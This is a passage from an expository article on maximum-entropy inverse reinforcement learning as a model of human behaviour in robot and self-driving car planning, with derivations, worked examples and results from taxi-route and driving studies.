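# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a model of people in robot planning, and its limits when an interaction can end in several ways

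## Planning around people who react

Robots that share space with people, such as self-driving cars and delivery robots, have to choose their movements while the people around them choose their own. What a person does next depends partly on what the robot does, so engineers who write planning software need a model of how people respond. One widely used model assumes that a person roughly maximises a reward, a numerical score that rises as things go the way the person wants. Researchers infer this reward from recordings of human behaviour. They disagree about how well the model works when an encounter can end in more than one way.

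In a simple case, two cars, one driven by a person and the other by a computer, travel side by side on a highway shortly before a junction, and each needs to move into the other's lane. Either can go first. If the robot car speeds up, the driver may brake and move in behind it; if the robot car slows down, the driver may take the gap in front. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (Schmerling, Leung and colleagues, 2017) centres on this manoeuvre, which is hard even for experienced drivers because nobody can tell at the start who will pass whom.

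The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines how the system will evolve, regardless of what happened earlier. For the lane swap, the state contains each car's position and speed along and across the road. An *action* is what a driver or a robot does in one time step, here an acceleration along the road and another across it. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as the whole swap from start to finish.

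Suppose a hundred drivers start in the same state and the robot car behaves the same way towards each of them. Some will pass in front of it and some will drop behind, with few in between. Each of these clusters of trajectories is a *mode*, and a distribution with more than one mode is *multimodal*. The average of the two clusters is a trajectory that stays level with the robot car until the road ends, which hardly any driver would choose. A forecast that reports only the average, even accurately, can therefore be badly wrong about what a driver will do.

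### Predicting people and then avoiding them

Robots have moved among the public since the 1990s, when the tour guides RHINO and MINERVA worked in museums in Bonn and Washington. Nearly every study of navigation among people before 2010 used an architecture that *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) calls "predict-then-act". The software forecasts where each person will go, marks those paths as obstacles, and searches for a route through the remaining space.

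The forecasts usually rested on simple assumptions. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) lists several used for autonomous cars: other drivers keep their current velocity, follow one of a few known trajectories, or act as a disturbance of limited size. Under all of these assumptions, the other driver's path does not depend on what the robot car does. Sadigh argues that this reduces interaction to obstacle avoidance and makes the cars defensive. A car that needs to merge waits for the other driver to pass, and a car stopped at an intersection has no way to signal another driver to go first.

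In the lane swap, a constant-velocity forecast keeps the human driver alongside the robot throughout. The cautious choice is to brake and fall in behind. If the human driver is also cautious and brakes too, the cars stay side by side as they approach the junction.

The problem is more severe in crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot problem", in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a workable path usually exists.

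Growing uncertainty is the obvious suspect. A common forecasting tool, the Kalman filter, tracks a moving object by a best guess of its position and velocity and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the spread of likely error. Looking ahead, the filter updates the spread at each step by

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^\top + F W F^\top ,$$

where $A$ encodes the assumed motion and the last term adds the effect of random accelerations. No measurements arrive from the future to shrink $\Sigma$, so under a constant-velocity model it keeps growing, and the region where each person might be soon covers the floor. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) describes the result as a trade between safety and "liveness", the robot's ability to get anything done. The system demonstrated there accepts a plan once the predicted chance of a collision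 is below 1%.

Better forecasts would cure the problem if uncertainty were the whole of it. In a later thesis, Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that they would not. Write $f^R$ for the robot's path, $f^1,\dots,f^n$ for the paths of $n$ people, and $z$ for the observations so far. The planner looks for the path with the lowest expected cost,

$$J(f^R) = \int c(f^R, f^1,\dots,f^n)\; p(f^1,\dots,f^n \mid z)\; df^1\cdots df^n ,$$

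where $c$ adds up the length of the path and penalties for collisions. Now grant the planner perfect forecasts. The distribution $p$ collapses onto the true paths $\bar z^1,\dots,\bar z^n$, and the expected cost becomes simply $c(f^R,\bar z^1,\dots,\bar z^n)$. The floor area is fixed, so each extra person leaves less of it free, and the cost of even the best path climbs as the crowd thickens. Putting the uncertainty back spreads the people over more of the floor and only makes matters worse.

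The proof assumes that people's paths stay the same whichever path the robot takes, but real pedestrians make room. In Trautman's example, a row of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. A planner with near-perfect forecasts of each walker still goes all the way around them, even when they would willingly move apart to let it through. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, though the recorded tracks show the people passing between one another. The argument is weaker for sparse crowds, where Trautman accepts that precise individual forecasts work well.

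Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. The cooperative planner multiplies separate forecasts for the robot and each person by a factor that falls whenever two paths come close, which favours joint futures in which everyone gives way a little. At densities near one person per square metre, the version that also modelled people's possible destinations performed about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is good evidence that ignoring people's reactions makes a planner less safe, though it comes from one room with overhead cameras and from the designer of the cooperative method. It leaves open how best to model the reactions. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also identifies ignoring these reactions as the problem and treats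 a model of mutual avoidance as a prerequisite for dense crowds.

Modelling reactions carries the opposite risk, of making the robot too aggressive. Trautman rejects forecasting people's paths conditional on the robot's path, arguing that if the model predicts everyone will give way, the robot behaves as if it controlled the crowd and becomes obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Sadigh's planner and that of Schmerling and colleagues both use such conditional forecasts, so the warning applies to them. It has less force if the model leaves a realistic chance that people will hold their course, since the forecast would not then justify the same aggression.

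Forecasting is still done separately from planning. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes prediction as one module that passes its output to a planner, and criticizes benchmarks for scoring that module in isolation. Forecasts now commonly include several plausible futures, but the survey's general formula takes only past observations as input, not what the robot is about to do.

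### Rewards, responses and short plans

To plan with reactions in mind, the software needs to represent what each party wants. The *reward* is a number attached to a state and the actions taken in it. Designers commonly build it from *features*, which are measured properties such as speed or the distance to the other car. Sadigh's model of a driver uses five: distance to the road's edges, distance to the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. The reward is their weighted sum,

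$$r_H(x,u_R,u_H) = w\cdot\phi(x,u_R,u_H),$$

where $x$ is the state, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the robot's and the human's actions, $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of *reward weights*. A driver in a hurry has a large weight on speed. The robot has a reward of its own, which its designers write.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. A crude policy for the lane swap is "move across once half a car length ahead". The standard setting for finding good policies is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(x'\mid x,u)$ of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ after action $u$, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets how much later rewards count. For the robot car, the transition probabilities must account for how the person in the next lane behaves.

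Such a process is *Markovian*, meaning that the future depends on the past only through the current state. This is a fair assumption for the mechanics of two cars, but less clearly so for the driver. One driver may brake to let the robot car in and then change their mind, while another holds a steady speed throughout. If both have the same position and velocity at some instant, a model whose state contains nothing else must predict the same behaviour from both.

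Computing an exact, complete policy for two interacting cars is too hard, so planners in this field use *model predictive control*. The software plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, observes the result, and plans again. Schmerling and colleagues plan 1.5 seconds ahead, in 15 steps of 0.1 seconds.

Each short plan still needs a forecast of the driver's actions over the same period. Sadigh gives two reasons not to treat the encounter as a full game, in which the driver and the robot car each try to influence the other. Solving such games takes too much computation to be practical, and people do not solve games in everyday tasks. It is also unclear which equilibrium to pick, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would abandon alone. The lane swap plausibly has one in which the robot car goes first and another in which the driver does.

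Sadigh's simplification is to suppose that the driver correctly anticipates the robot's short plan and replies to it as well as possible. This reply is the *best response*, the action sequence that maximises the driver's total reward $R_H$ over the horizon with the robot's plan held fixed:

$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H).$$

The robot then picks the plan whose consequences, reply included, it scores highest:

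$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big).$$

This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower best-responds. In the lane swap, the software might compute that the driver's best reply to "accelerate" is to brake and the best reply to "ease off" is to go ahead, then choose whichever pair suits the robot car better. The planner predicts exactly one reply to each plan. Even if braking scores only slightly higher than accelerating in the driver's reward, the planner predicts braking and keeps no record of how close the scores were.

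### Inferring a reward from behaviour

All of this requires knowing the driver's reward weights, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers instead infer a reward that would explain *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy.

The inverse problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out one answer. A driver who brakes in the lane swap may fear a collision, may be in no hurry, or may like to be courteous, and a recording of the braking fits all three. Gammelli and colleagues state the difficulty formally. For a policy $\pi$, let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature along the trajectories it produces. With a linear reward, the value of the policy is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the demonstrator's policy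 $\pi^*$ is optimal, the true weights must satisfy

$$w\cdot\mu(\pi^*) \;\ge\; w\cdot\mu(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi .$$

Setting every weight to zero satisfies this inequality, since both sides are then zero. Any behavior is optimal under a zero reward, so it is consistent with every possible demonstration without explaining any of them. Excluding the zero reward still does not determine a unique reward, because doubling all the weights preserves the inequality and quite different rewards can share an optimal policy.

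Real drivers also make mistakes, such as misjudging gaps, so there may be no non-zero reward weights that make their recorded behaviour optimal. The zero reward can then be the only one that fits. A usable method therefore needs an additional principle for choosing among rewards and some tolerance for error. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning provides both by making a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a driver's poor choices are unlikely but still possible.

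### Three ways to use the model, or replace it

Sadigh proposes fitting such a reward and then planning as if the other driver will respond to the car's actions in whatever way maximizes it. This prediction is simple, but it is quick enough to compute on the road and lets a car influence other drivers, whereas older planners could only wait for them.

Schmerling and colleagues prefer to learn the distribution of human responses directly from recorded encounters, using a neural network that takes the history of the encounter and the robot's candidate plan as input. Their planner samples many possible responses to each plan and makes no assumption about what the driver wants, but they acknowledge that this approach needs considerably more data.

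A planner can also keep the reward model and plan over the whole distribution of trajectories that the model defines, weighting both orders of passing by their probabilities. Schmerling and colleagues remark that the earlier driving planner used the probabilistic reading of the reward when fitting the human model but not when choosing the robot's actions, which leaves room for this approach.

The first disagreement is about where the single predicted outcome comes from. If it comes from the reward model itself, the model has to be abandoned, but if it appears only when the planner replaces a distribution with a best response, a different planner could remove it. The second is about history. A reward defined on the present positions and speeds of two cars cannot reflect whether a driver has already hesitated, and how much adding to the state can fix this is debatable. The third is about richer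 features, which make the model harder to interpret. Schmerling and colleagues grant that a weighted sum of enough sufficiently complex features can approximate any distribution over human actions, but researchers typically apply the method to a handful of features that a person can interpret. A weight on "distance to the other car" is much easier to understand than a weight on the output of a neural network.

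## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits reward weights

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning requires the fitted model to reproduce the average features of the recorded behaviour and otherwise to favour no trajectory over another. These two requirements lead to the exponential rule for trajectory probabilities and to a fitting procedure that can run on a whole city's road network.

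### Matching average features

Write $f(\tau)$ for the list of feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns on a drive. With a linear reward, the total reward of the trajectory is $w\cdot f(\tau)$. The average feature totals over $m$ demonstrations are

$$\bar f = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f(\tau_i).$$

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng proposed to stop looking for the demonstrator's true weights and to look instead for a policy with the same expected feature totals. Gammelli and colleagues set out why this is enough for imitation. Suppose that the expected totals $\mu(\pi)$ of the imitating policy lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's totals $\mu(\pi^*)$, and that the true weights have length at most 1. The values of the two policies then differ by

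$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi^*)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi^*)\| \;\le\; \epsilon .$$

The imitator therefore does almost as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, whatever that reward is. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below $\epsilon$.

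A robot car merging into traffic has to predict how likely the other driver is to brake, and matching averages does not settle such probabilities. Suppose there are three routes to work, with 0, 1 and 2 left turns, and recorded drivers make 0.5 left turns on average. Half of them may take the first route and half the second, or three quarters may take the first and a quarter the third. Both distributions match the average, and so does every mixture of the two. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), who introduced the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that more than one distribution matches the averages whenever the demonstrator is imperfect, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them.

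Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich proposed an earlier remedy, maximum-margin planning, in 2006. It looks for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a margin, which is wider for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. It allows violations of the margin but penalises them. Gammelli and colleagues see this tolerance as an advantage when the demonstrator makes mistakes, but Ziebart and colleagues expect the method to do badly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which is common with real drivers. The method also finds a best path but assigns no probabilities to paths.

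### Maximising entropy under the constraint

The entropy of a distribution $P$ over trajectories,

$$H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau),$$

measures how spread out it is. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues take from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, recommends the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the data. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a justification that does not depend on intuitions about ignorance. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy choice keeps the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss as small as possible.

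The problem is then to maximise $H(P)$ subject to two constraints, $\sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau)=\bar f$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau)=1$. Give the first constraint a list of Lagrange multipliers $w$ and the second a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau)-\bar f\Big)+\lambda\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)-1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

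$$-\log P(\tau)-1+w\cdot f(\tau)+\lambda=0,$$

so $P(\tau)=e^{\lambda-1}e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}$. The factor $e^{\lambda-1}$ is the same for every trajectory, and the probabilities must add up to one, which fixes it:

$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{1}{Z(w)}\,e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau')}.$$

$Z$ is the partition function. The reward weights enter this derivation as multipliers on the constraints, and are only afterwards interpreted as what a person wants. Gleave and Toyer call that interpretation "(somewhat) justified", because the resulting policy obeys equations similar to those for an ordinary reward-maximiser.

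In the example with three routes there is one weight. Put $q=e^w$, so that the routes have probabilities in the ratio $1:q:q^2$. The average number of left turns must be 0.5:

$$\frac{q+2q^2}{1+q+q^2}=0.5\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 3q^2+q-1=0 .$$

The positive root is $q\approx0.434$, so $w\approx-0.83$, and the three routes have probabilities of about 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. Each extra left turn multiplies a route's probability by about 0.43. The entropy is about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the even split between the first two routes and 0.56 for the split between the first and third.

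The model assigns equal probability to two trajectories with equal reward, however different they look. In the lane swap, for example, passing in front and dropping behind are equally probable if they have the same reward. If one has a slightly higher reward, it is only slightly more probable than the other.

The size of the weights now matters too. Doubling them all would not change a perfect demonstrator's choices, but in this model it makes the predicted choices more consistent. In the example, doubling $w$ to $-1.67$ raises the first route's share from 62% to 82% and lowers the average to about 0.21 left turns, which no longer fits the recordings. The overall size of the weights therefore acts as an inverse temperature, and the data determine it.

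Fitting can still leave some ambiguity in the reward weights. If a feature has the same total on every trajectory, its contribution cancels between the numerator and denominator of the trajectory probability, so the demonstrations can't determine its weight. Gleave and Toyer raise the more practical concern that two rewards may fit the same demonstrations but differ in states that no demonstrator visited. A robot that drives in a new way can bring people into such states.

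### Fitting as maximum likelihood

The multipliers still need values. The average log-probability that the model gives to the demonstrations is

$$L(w)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log P(\tau_i\mid w)=w\cdot\bar f-\log Z(w).$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ is $\frac1Z\sum_\tau f(\tau)e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}$, which is the model's own expected feature total. Hence

$$\nabla L(w)=\bar f-\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid w)f(\tau).$$

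The gradient is the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when the constraint holds, so the maximum-likelihood weights equal the maximum-entropy multipliers, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the result.

The fitting procedure compares the two totals and adjusts the weights. Suppose the three-route example starts at $w=0$. Each route has probability one third, the expected number of left turns is 1, and the gradient is $0.5-1=-0.5$. A full step changes $w$ to $-0.5$, which lowers the expected number of left turns to 0.68. A second step changes $w$ to $-0.68$ and lowers the expected number to 0.58. The steps shrink as $w$ approaches $-0.83$.

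Gradient steps cannot get stuck at a separate local peak of $L$ because its second derivative is minus the variance of the feature total, or minus the covariance matrix when there are several features. (Ziebart and colleagues call the function convex, which is true of $-L$.) This result depends on the reward being linear in the weights. Gleave and Toyer note that the likelihood view also allows non-linear rewards such as neural networks, but the feature-matching justification then no longer applies.

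If no driver in a small sample turned left, $\bar f$ is zero and the fitted weight goes to minus infinity. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model with an algorithm that pulls weights towards zero, which corresponds to allowing for some uncertainty in the measured averages. They also note that the sampling error in those averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

### The backward and forward passes

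The gradient requires an average over every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them all by using a method similar to one for labelling sequences of words. The method assumes a finite set of states, such as road segments, each with a reward $r(x)$.

The backward pass computes, for every state $x$, a number $Z_x$ that sums $e^{\text{total reward}}$ over all paths from $x$ to the destination. It starts with $Z=1$ at the destination and works outwards:

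$$Z_{x,u}=e^{r(x)}\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,u)\,Z_{x'},\qquad Z_x=\sum_u Z_{x,u}.$$

After enough repetitions to cover the longest path of interest, the ratio $\pi(u\mid x)=Z_{x,u}/Z_x$ is the probability of taking action $u$ in state $x$. An action is likely if many high-reward paths begin with it.

The forward pass sends probability through the network from the starting state. With $D_{x,t}$ as the probability of being in state $x$ at step $t$,

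$$D_{x',t+1}=\sum_x\sum_u D_{x,t}\,\pi(u\mid x)\,p(x'\mid x,u).$$

Adding up $D_{x,t}$ over time gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the expected feature totals used in the gradient. The program then adjusts the weights and runs both passes again. Computation time grows in proportion to the number of steps and the number of possible transitions, so long trips remain manageable.

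If path length is unlimited and the map contains loops, the number of paths can grow with length faster than each path's term in $Z$ shrinks. $Z$ is then infinite even when every reward is negative. Discounting or a fixed maximum path length prevents this.

### Label bias

Adding up whole paths gives different answers from an older model of imperfect choice, in which a person in state $x$ picks each action $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(x,u)}$. Here $Q^*(x,u)$ is the total reward of the best continuation after action $u$. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. One road out of A is path 3, and the other forks into paths 1 and 2.

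If all rewards are zero, the backward pass counts paths, giving $Z=1$ at B, $Z=2$ at the fork and $Z=3$ at A. The driver takes path 3 with probability one third and heads for the fork with probability two thirds, then chooses evenly between paths 1 and 2, so each path has probability one third. In the action-based model, the two roads out of A have equally good best continuations, so each gets probability one half, and the fork splits its half evenly. Path 3 therefore gets 50% and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. These probabilities also change for the return trip from B to A, though the roads are the same.

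This distortion is called *label bias*. Probability is divided only among paths that branch off at the same point, so paths through a part of the map with many junctions lose probability. The path with the highest reward may then not be the most likely one, and weights fitted with such a model have to compensate for the layout of the junctions.

Counting whole paths also gives extra probability to options that come in several near-identical versions. If engineers divide path 3 into two parallel carriageways, the maximum-entropy model has four equally good paths, and that corridor's share rises from a third to a half, although drivers have no meaningful new choice. In continuous movement, too, a manoeuvre that can be done in many slightly different ways gets more probability than an equally rewarding one that must be done precisely.

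### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on routes driven by 25 Yellow Cab drivers over twelve weeks. The GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. After matching the records to the road map and splitting them into about 13,000 trips, they discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. The map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. The model's 22 features measured a route's mileage by road type, speed and number of lanes, and counted its turns of each kind.

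Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and destination. The researchers measured how much of the distance the model's most likely route shared with the real one, and counted the trips on which at least 90% of the distance matched.

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
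| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model is best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. It is only one or two percentage points better than the action-based model at predicting single routes. Its advantage in log probability is more impressive, since in natural logarithms the gap means it gives a typical trip nearly three times as much probability. That figure needs some caution because Ziebart and colleagues describe it as a result for training trips in their text but for withheld trips in their table. They also fitted the model over a limited class of reasonably good paths to save time. If the action-based model had to spread its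 probability over all paths, part of its deficit comes from that larger set.

The researchers fixed motorway driving at 65 miles per hour, which let them express each weight in seconds, as the delay a driver would accept to avoid a turn or a mile of local road. Each additional road segment added a penalty of 1.4 seconds, which made routes with many short streets less attractive.

*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to the features. The model then matched 82.6% of the distance, and 61.0% of trips matched at least 90%. Models that predicted each turn from the current position and goal, without using rewards, reached about 62% and 30% on the same two measures. Such models must estimate separate turn probabilities for each destination from very few trips,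 whereas reward weights carry over from one destination to another. The advantage was much smaller in a preliminary test on the daily activities of 12,248 people, where encoding a person's day took 118.3 bits with this model and 122.6 with a simple Markov model.

Choosing a route is also an easier problem than swapping lanes, because it doesn't involve another driver who brakes or accelerates in response. The Pittsburgh taxi results therefore support the model as an account of preferences, but they don't test how well it describes interaction.

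Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) proved in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two passes of the published 2008 algorithm give only approximate feature totals for some problems with random transitions. Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their counterexample is a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The forward pass then spreads its visits evenly whatever the reward is, while the exponential model gives higher probability to trajectories through rewarding states. Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact version and compared it with the 2008 algorithm on a 16-state grid where moves can slip. From 50 demonstrations, the exact version recovered rewards with an average error of 55, compared with 634 for the 2008 algorithm.

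They then repeated the taxi study in Porto, with 19,359 trips on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact version predicted routes best, while the 2008 algorithm did much worse than guessing the shortest route. The 2008 algorithm assumes trips of equal length, but these ran from 5 to 400 segments. Ziebart and colleagues may have avoided this problem in Pittsburgh by considering only reasonably good paths. Random transitions cannot explain the Porto result, because the map has none. The poor predictions came from how the 2008 algorithm computes the averages, since the exponential model predicted routes well when they were computed exactly.

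### Maximum causal entropy

The derivation so far assumes that a person's actions fully determine what happens. When outcomes are partly random, the entropy of a trajectory has two sources, as Gleave and Toyer show:

$$H(\text{trajectory})=\underbrace{\sum_t H(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t)}_{\text{luck}}+\underbrace{\sum_t H(u_t\mid x_t)}_{\text{choice}} .$$

Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain results, merely because they are uncertain. *Maximum causal entropy*, which Ziebart introduced in 2010, keeps only the second term, the *causal entropy*. Each choice may depend on the past but not on how later events turn out. In the words of *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this removes the "bonus entropy" that the environment supplies. The solution is a recursion known as soft value iteration,

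$$Q(x,u)=r(x,u)+\mathbb E[V(x')],\qquad V(x)=\log\sum_u e^{Q(x,u)},\qquad \pi(u\mid x)=e^{Q(x,u)-V(x)} .$$

When transitions are deterministic, $V(x)$ is just $\log Z_x$ and the two methods agree.

The difference can be large when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe road has reward 2, and a shortcut has reward 4 half the time and $-10$ the other half. One extension of the exponential formula multiplies each trajectory's $e^{\text{reward}}$ by the probability of its random events. The safe road then scores $e^2\approx7.4$ and the shortcut $\tfrac12e^4+\tfrac12e^{-10}\approx27.3$, so the model predicts that 79% of drivers take the shortcut, as if they could influence which outcome they get. Maximum causal entropy instead uses the shortcut's average reward, $-3$, and predicts that fewer than 1% take it.

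Snoswell and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that match the features, the extended formula gives the one closest to the environment's own random behaviour, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This justifies the formula statistically, but for it to describe the drivers in the example, they would still have to control which half of the risk they got. The formula is still used. Gammelli and colleagues give it for random environments in their 2026 textbook, and *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), which infers what goal a demonstrator was pursuing, uses it as the likelihood of a trajectory.

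The issue is often small for two cars. Once the robot's short plan is fixed and the cars' mechanics are treated as deterministic, the driver's actions alone determine the outcome, so the plain exponential model applies.

### Continuous actions

Steering and braking vary continuously, but the backward pass needs a finite list of states. Dividing each of the lane swap's eight state variables into 100 levels would give a grid of $10^{16}$ states. Without a grid, $Z$ becomes an integral over every possible sequence of actions, which nobody can compute exactly for a realistic reward.

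Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace the integral with one that has a formula. They assume deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps, so the starting state and the list of actions $u$ determine the whole trajectory. Let $R(u)$ be its total reward. The exact model is

$$P(u\mid x_0)=\frac{e^{R(u)}}{\int e^{R(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u}.$$

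Now approximate the reward near the demonstration $u$ by its slope and curvature. With $d=\tilde u-u$, gradient $g=\partial R/\partial u$ and Hessian $H=\partial^2R/\partial u^2$, the matrix of second derivatives,

$$R(\tilde u)\approx R(u)+g^\top d+\tfrac12 d^\top H d .$$

Put this into the integral. The term $e^{R(u)}$ appears above and below the line and cancels. Completing the square gives

$$g^\top d+\tfrac12d^\top Hd=\tfrac12(Hd+g)^\top H^{-1}(Hd+g)-\tfrac12g^\top H^{-1}g .$$

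If the reward curves downwards in every direction, what remains is a Gaussian integral. For a list of $n$ action values it equals $(2\pi)^{n/2}\,|{-H}|^{-1/2}\,e^{-\frac12g^\top H^{-1}g}$. The log-likelihood of the demonstration is therefore

$$\log P(u\mid x_0)\approx\tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|{-H}|-\tfrac n2\log2\pi .$$

This is a Laplace approximation. The first term is zero at a peak of the reward and negative elsewhere, so it favours weights under which the demonstrator could not have increased the reward by making small changes to the demonstration. The second term favours weights that make the peak sharp. The all-zero reward now scores poorly because it has no peak.

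A single action makes the trade-off visible. Let the reward be $-\tfrac k2(u-c)^2$, where $c$ is the ideal braking force and $k$ is the weight on departures from it. Then $g=-k(u-c)$ and $H=-k$, and the formula becomes

$$-\tfrac k2(u-c)^2+\tfrac12\log k-\tfrac12\log2\pi,$$

which is exactly a Gaussian centred on $c$ with variance $1/k$. A large $k$ sharpens the peak but makes every miss costly. The best value of $1/k$ is the average squared miss in the recordings, so careful drivers get a large weight and erratic ones a small weight.

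The formula uses only information from near the demonstration, so the demonstration needs to be only *locally* optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes each turn perfectly on an indirect route. In the lane swap, suppose a driver drops behind neatly, but the current weights give the best way of going ahead a total reward 3 points higher. If the two peaks have the same shape, the exact model assigns dropping behind a probability of about 5%, and fitting it will change the weights to make going ahead less attractive. The approximate likelihood leaves going ahead out of the normalisation, so it measures only how well the driver dropped behind.

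Computing the likelihood directly takes time proportional to the cube of the trajectory's length. Levine and Koltun reduce this to time proportional to the length by treating the dynamics as linear around each demonstration. If the weights are poorly chosen, a demonstration may lie in a valley of the reward, where the log-likelihood is undefined. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial feature that curves the reward downwards everywhere, give it enough weight at the start to turn each valley into a peak, and reduce that weight to zero during the fit.

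They first tested the method on simulated movement across a plane, where the true reward had a peak in the middle and four pits around it. Their method found the right behaviour as the number of examples grew, even though the examples were only locally optimal. The original maximum-entropy method, which worked on a grid, did not, because it treated every detour as evidence about the reward. In tests with a jointed robot arm, the grid became unmanageable beyond two joints, while their method kept working as they added more.

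The driving test used sixteen 13-second examples of people driving a simulated car in an aggressive, evasive or tailgating style. The reward was non-linear and based on speed, lane position and closeness to other cars, where "close" means within two car lengths. Levine and Koltun compared trajectories planned with each fitted reward to new human drives from the same starting points.

| Style | Average speed, fitted / human | Time close behind others | Time close in front of others |
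|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 km/h | 3.5 / 3.5 s | 12.5 / 16.7 s |
| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 km/h | 7.2 / 4.5 s | 3.7 / 2.8 s |
| Tailgating | 97.5 / 115.3 km/h | 111.0 / 99.5 s | 0.0 / 7.0 s |

The styles are easy to tell apart, so at most a few minutes of driving were enough to capture what distinguished them. The fit is less accurate in detail, especially for the tailgater, who drove 18 km/h faster than predicted from the fitted reward. The figures are also averages over whole drives, so they do not measure whether the model would have predicted a particular driver's decision at a particular moment.

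Levine and Koltun acknowledge that when people do choose the best of all available routes, local fitting does not use that information and so learns less from each example than a global method would. It also needs features that change smoothly, since a feature that jumps, such as a penalty for touching a line, has no useful gradient.

### The exponential model in current research

Later researchers have extended the model more often than they have replaced it. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes many current methods of inverse reinforcement learning as based on maximum entropy or its causal form. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the causal form to mean-field games, which describe populations so large that each member responds to the crowd as a whole. As with a single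 driver, the method chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy among all those that match the expert's long-run feature averages.

Research on driving now sometimes uses the model for one part of a larger system. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, reduce a driver's preferences to a single angle $\alpha$, called social value orientation, which sets the balance between the driver's own reward and that of the surrounding traffic:

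$$R_\alpha=\cos\alpha\;R_{\text{own}}+\sin\alpha\;R_{\text{group}} .$$

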